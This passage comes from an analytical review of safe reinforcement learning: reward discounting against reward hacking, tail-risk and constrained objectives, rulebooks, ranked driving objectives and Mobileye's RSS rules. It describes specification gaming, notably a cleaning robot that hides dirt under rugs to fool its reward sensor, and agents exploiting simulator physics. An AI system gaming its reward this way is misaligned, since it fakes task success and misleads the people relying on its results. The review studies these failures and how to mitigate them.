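Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, drops the model of the designer and looks for signs that a reward is unreliable. The method trains several estimates of how good each action is and also collects several people's ratings of it. It then scores action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\bigr)}$$

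Here $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ measures how much the estimates disagree, and $\sigma_h$ measures how much the human raters disagree. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the discount, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of disagreement. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the designer's skill.) With the paper's settings of $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an action with an average estimate of 10 scores 10 if there is no disagreement, and 5 if the two disagreements add up to 1.

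For harmful actions, the formula raises the score when people disagree, instead of lowering it. An action with an estimate of −10 scores −10 if everyone agrees and −5 if the disagreements add up to 1. If the three lava candidates were three people's ratings, the score for crossing would rise from −7 to about −1, and the robot would cross. Singha's proofs that the score is well behaved cover only estimates of zero or above.

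The main tests used small grids with a goal worth 10 points and traps worth 4, which the agent was supposed to avoid. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard learning algorithm entered traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 attempts. With discounting, the number fell 93.6% to 274. Three methods designed to make training more conservative did no better than the standard algorithm.

Although the agent avoided traps, it seems to have hardly ever reached the goal on this grid. Its average reward was only 1.23, while a direct trip to the goal earns more than 8 points and the traps it did enter would have added about 11. Singha presents the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided the traps, but the reward would also be low if the agent could not recognize success.

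The results on the smallest grid are inconsistent. The agent's average observed return of 9.1 fits a direct trip to the goal, but its average true return of −4.0 is what it would get if it used all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Singha defines the alignment gap as the difference between these two returns and reports it as 3.2, but the averages differ by 13.1.

Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, apparently by exploiting faults in the physics, while the discounted version stayed near 110. A reference robot trained with a penalty for jerky joints had roughly the same return as the discounted version, but this does not establish that the two robots walked similarly. Training with several estimates took two to three times as much computation.

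Three simulated raters, rather than people, supplied the ratings in these experiments, and Singha gave one of them five times as much random noise at the traps as elsewhere. The extra noise therefore marked exactly the places the method was supposed to avoid. The method would get no such signal from people who all made the same mistake, such as judges watching a gripper that only appears to be holding an object.

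## Taking safety out of the weighted sum

Even a loss function that nobody doubts can favour a gamble its designers would refuse, because a disaster adds to the average loss only in proportion to its probability. Suppose policy A has a loss of 1 on every trip, while policy B has a loss of 900 on one trip in 1,000 and zero on the rest. B's average loss is 0.9, so training that minimises the average favours B.

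### The worst 1% of trips

Tail-risk measures score a policy by its worst outcomes. One of them, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean cost over a chosen share of the worst trips. The worst 1% is ten trips in every 1,000, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{1\%}(A) = 1 \qquad \text{CVaR}_{1\%}(B) = \frac{900 + 9\times 0}{10} = 90$$

and A now looks far better. In fact, CVaR prefers A for any share below 90%. A simpler measure, the cost that a policy stays within on 99% of its trips, would miss the problem because B costs nothing on 99.9% of them.

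Estimated CVaR reflects only the disasters that appear in the data. In 500 trips, B has a 61% chance of producing none, in which case its estimated CVaR is 0. Using CVaR also does not change the reward formula. The collision penalty and the points for progress are still added together within each trip, so CVaR does not correct a penalty that is too small.

### A limit on harm and its price

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm in a separate total. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with intersections, uses the standard form:

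$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

$J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected cost of safety violations, and $b$ is the limit on that cost. The designer now has to decide how many crashes are acceptable instead of how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a multiplier $\lambda$. They train the policy on $J_R - \lambda J_C$ and keep correcting $\lambda$ in small steps of size $\eta$:

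$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\bigr)$$

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes the multiplier as adjusting the penalty to the degree of violation. The penalty on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

For example, suppose that fast driving earns 10 points a trip and crashes twice in 1,000 trips, slow driving earns 8 points and crashes once in 2,000, and the limit is one crash in 1,000. When the penalty per crash is low, fast driving scores better and breaks the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. The two styles score the same at about 1,333 points per crash, and slow driving scores better above that. If the designer doubles every reward for progress, the penalty settles at about 2,667 without anyone retuning it, whereas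 a collision penalty set by hand would become half as strict.

The policy will cause as much harm as the limit allows if doing so increases progress. In this example, driving fast on a third of trips gives exactly one crash per 1,000 trips. The multiplier $\lambda$ is also only as reliable as the crash count used to set it. When crashes are rare, $\lambda$ falls during every long stretch without one.

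A limit on the average cost can miss rare, severe failures, just as the average itself can. A limit of 0.95 on the mean cost would accept policy B and reject policy A. The limit of one crash in 1,000 trips would also accept a car that never crashes in clear weather but crashes on one foggy trip in ten, if only 1% of trips are foggy. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods that limit expected cost still enter unsafe states too often for driving, and adds a short-term constraint to the long-term one. Another option is to limit the CVaR. A limit of 10 on the worst 1% would accept A and reject B.

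### Dirt under a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a small simulation to show what a separate cost can and cannot fix. A robot has 40 steps to clean a five-by-five room with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The designed reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so both methods raise it. The true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

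| | Sensor reward only | With a cost for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units of dirt delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |

The penalty is 1 for each rug and 1 for holding undelivered dirt at the end, and Osei fixed its multiplier at 2. Hiding a unit of dirt therefore gains 1 point and loses 2. Because the multiplier is fixed, this is still a weighted sum with a well-chosen extra term.

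The cost accounts for only part of the second robot's improvement. The second robot also trained for 800 attempts instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the true score fell back towards the first robot's.

Osei says the second robot's final policy abandons no dirt, but its recorded cost of 1 with no rugs means it finished still holding a unit of dirt. Discounting may explain this. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a penalty of 2 that is 14 or more steps away counts for less than the 1 point the robot gets immediately for picking up the dirt.

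Osei also proves that, in this room, the gain in the sensor reading equals the true score plus the cost. A hard cap of $K$ on the cost would therefore keep the true score within $K$ of the sensor's gain on every attempt, but Osei did not train a robot with such a cap. The published check of the equation is doubtful for the first robot, because it lists a gain of 2 when the reading must have risen from 20 to 23. The proof also depends on the cost covering every way to fool the sensor. A designer can list those ways for a room with six possible actions, but would struggle to do so for a street.

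### Rules in order of priority

A constrained policy can still accept more harm in return for progress until it reaches the limit on harm, whereas ranking the objectives rules out that trade. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to plan its cars' paths.

Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and some rules have priority over others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on a rule, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The measures are graded because a car may have to break a rule. A speed rule, for example, can measure the time spent above the limit. A rule against harm can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Such a rule, which Uber's car in Tempe lacked,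 favors braking even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

A rulebook can leave some priorities undecided. In one example, a car meets an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane line to leave more room. The rule against being blocked outranks the rules on clearance and lane keeping, so stopping ranks last. Clearance and lane keeping have no order between them, so the other two options remain unranked until someone adds a priority.

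The order of the rules can matter as much as any weight. Censi and colleagues tested their planner in an unavoidable collision, with two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When the rules scored every collision by impact speed, regardless of fault, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A rulebook that ranked injuries above fault could reverse that choice.

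Censi and colleagues think regulators should set the priorities about safety and liability, after public discussion. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

### When safety first means staying parked

Suppose the top-ranked objective is to minimise the probability of a collision. If staying parked carries no risk and a trip has a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, the car will stay parked, because no amount of progress can make up for any added risk of collision. The weighted rewards in the driving audit had the opposite flaw, ranking a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked.

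Rulebooks avoid the problem by scoring a predicted outcome. If the planned path touches nothing, its collision score is exactly zero. That ties with staying parked, so the choice between them depends on the lower-priority rules. But if the planner gave every moving path a small probability of collision, there would be no tie, and staying parked would rank first again. Somebody would then have to choose how small a risk to treat as zero.

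### Five ranked objectives at an intersection

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) builds a ranking of driving objectives into training. Safety, meaning no collisions and no leaving the road, comes first. Risk, which covers keeping clear of other road users, comes second, followed by lane keeping, progress and comfort.

Their network has a separate output for each objective, which estimates the range of future returns for each action. The algorithm first compares the actions in pairs on safety and discards any action that a surviving one beats by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then compares the undecided pairs on risk, then on each remaining objective in order of priority. A lower-ranked objective cannot reverse an earlier decision. The car picks at random from the actions left at the end. Training updates each objective's estimates using only the actions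 that survived the comparison on that objective.

The tolerance keeps the car moving. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that, under strict priority, a negligible gain in clearance could outweigh a lot of progress and leave the car stationary.

They trained cars to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them on three intersections not in the training set. One baseline trained on a weighted sum of the same five objectives. Another used the same sum but had as many outputs as the ranked network, to check whether the extra size explained any gain. The table gives averages over three training runs and shows traffic density as a share of the maximum.

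| Traffic density | Collisions: weighted sum | Collisions: larger weighted network | Collisions: ranked | Successful trips: weighted sum | Successful trips: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 73.7% | 81.6% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 45.1% | 31.4% | 51.3% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 43.4% | 63.7% |

The car with ranked objectives did better at every density, but in the densest traffic it still crashed on more than a third of its trips. Ranking safety first only helps if the network estimates safety correctly, and when the safety estimates for different actions are within the tolerance, the car chooses between them based on progress.

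The results depended heavily on the size of the tolerance. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the ranked car crashed on 51.2% of trips in the densest traffic, more often than the larger weighted network. A tolerance also allows small risks however often they recur. If a car makes ten decisions a second and each adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the added risk over an hour is about 3.5%.

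One variant applied the ranking only when choosing actions, not in training. It crashed on 13.6%, 27.7% and 33.5% of trips at the three traffic densities, less often than the version in the table each time. At the two higher densities, 4–5% of its trips ended without a crash, a departure from the road or a success, presumably because the car waited too long. Abouelazm and colleagues call the version in the table their best configuration. It completed more trips in dense traffic, but they rank safety above progress. The two versions' collision rates differ by only 2 to 4 percentage points. This is roughly the spread between runs at the two lower densities and less than half the spread in the densest traffic, so luck may explain part of the difference.

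### A comparison that reduces to an average

Abouelazm and colleagues designed their comparison of actions, called quantile dominance, to use the whole range of possible returns instead of one summary number. Let $Z_k(a)$ be the estimated return of action $a$ at the $k$-th of $K$ quantiles, from its worst outcomes to its best. The score of an action is its average distance from the best return that any action achieves at each quantile:

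$$\text{score}(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|Z_k(a) - Z^*_k\bigr|, \qquad Z^*_k = \max_{a'} Z_k(a')$$

No action can exceed $Z^*_k$, so each distance is simply $Z^*_k - Z_k(a)$. When the algorithm subtracts one action's score from another's, the $Z^*_k$ terms cancel:

$$\text{score}(a) - \text{score}(a') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} Z_k(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} Z_k(a')$$

This is the difference between the two average returns. The paper first rescales the estimates for each objective, which doesn't change this result if every action and quantile gets the same rescaling. Policy B is ahead of policy A by 0.1 in this comparison, as it is with the plain average.

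The improvement over the weighted sum is therefore more likely to come from the separate outputs and the ranking, since special attention to rare disasters cannot explain it. A version that compared actions by CVaR did worst, with collisions on 73.8% of trips in the densest traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the information that a single statistic discards, but their own comparison also amounts to a single statistic. Noise is a more likely explanation, because estimates of the tail rest on the fewest examples.

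### Rules that the policy cannot learn away

All of these methods learn about crashes by having them, which becomes impractical once crashes are rare enough. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider trips that end in an accident with probability $p$. An accident scores $-r$, and any other trip scores between −1 and 1. To keep accidents that rare, $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$, which makes the variance of the score about $pr^2$. If $p$ is one in a billion and $r$ is 10 billion, the standard deviation is about 316,000 points. The first accident would come after about a billion trips, and estimating the average score to within about one point would take 100 billion.

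One proposal is to put hard constraints outside the learned part of the system. A learned policy chooses the car's desired speed, its position in the lane, and which vehicles it should give way to. A conventional planner then finds the path that best fits those choices without leaving the road or coming close to where it predicts another vehicle will be. These constraints apply however large the reward for progress. The paper's experiment with merging traffic used proprietary software, and the paper describes it as a demonstration that others cannot reproduce.

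Such a filter also changes what the policy learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the agent can choose only actions allowed by a separate calculation, so it never receives the collision penalty. If the filter later fails to account for a cyclist, the policy will not have learned caution from collisions.

### A safe following distance

The best-known set of outside rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS requires that a car never cause an accident, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. The paper rejects absolute safety as a requirement because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot guarantee that its neighbours won't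 hit it, and a car banned from such situations would have to stay parked.

One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The minimum distance to the car in front is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, and $b_f$ is the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 3$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ m/s²,

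$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}$$

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front if the front car stays within its limits and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof for travel along a lane. The full set of rules also covers lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and there would be no collisions if every road user complied with it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

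A proof is attractive because testing cannot reach the same standard. By the 2017 paper's estimate, showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### Who decides how hard a car can brake

The formula's braking and acceleration figures set the balance between safety and progress, much as weights would. The following values all assume that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before.

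| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 m |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m |
| 4 | No limit | 68 m |

Raising the rear car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required distance from 43 metres to 24. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 4 m/s², a 24-metre gap is too short. In the worst case that the formula allows for, the car would hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more.

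Cautious figures have a drawback. A gap of 43 metres at 20 m/s is more than two seconds, and other drivers may keep moving into it, which forces the car to brake again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the figures, with different values for rain, ice and snow. Publicly chosen figures in physical units are an improvement on a hidden weight in a reward, but the figures themselves can also be misspecified.

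### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee applies to the road as the car's sensors report it. The 2017 paper lists the possible errors: missed objects, nonexistent objects, wrong positions or speeds, and mistakes about what an object means. For much of the time before the Tempe crash, Uber's system classified the woman with the bicycle as a vehicle or a stationary object in the next lane. With that information, RSS would probably have let the SUV drive on.

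Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, which reduces the testing each system needs. If each system makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one system's errors come from something that also makes the other fail, such as thick fog or an object missing from both sets of training data, they will fail together about once in three million hours, more than 300 times as often.

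RSS also names situations that a car may disregard as unreasonable. The car can assume, for example, that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out faster than a set speed. If that speed is low, the car can pass without slowing much, and it bears no responsibility when a child runs out faster. The car must still try to avoid the child once she is visible, but by then it may be too late. A Waymo car hit a girl in this situation in Santa Monica. Whether RSS would have required the car to approach more slowly depends on the child's assumed maximum speed.

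Some situations fall outside the rules. The five principles behind RSS concern collisions that have not happened yet: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. None of them would have required Cruise's taxi to stay where it was with a pedestrian underneath.
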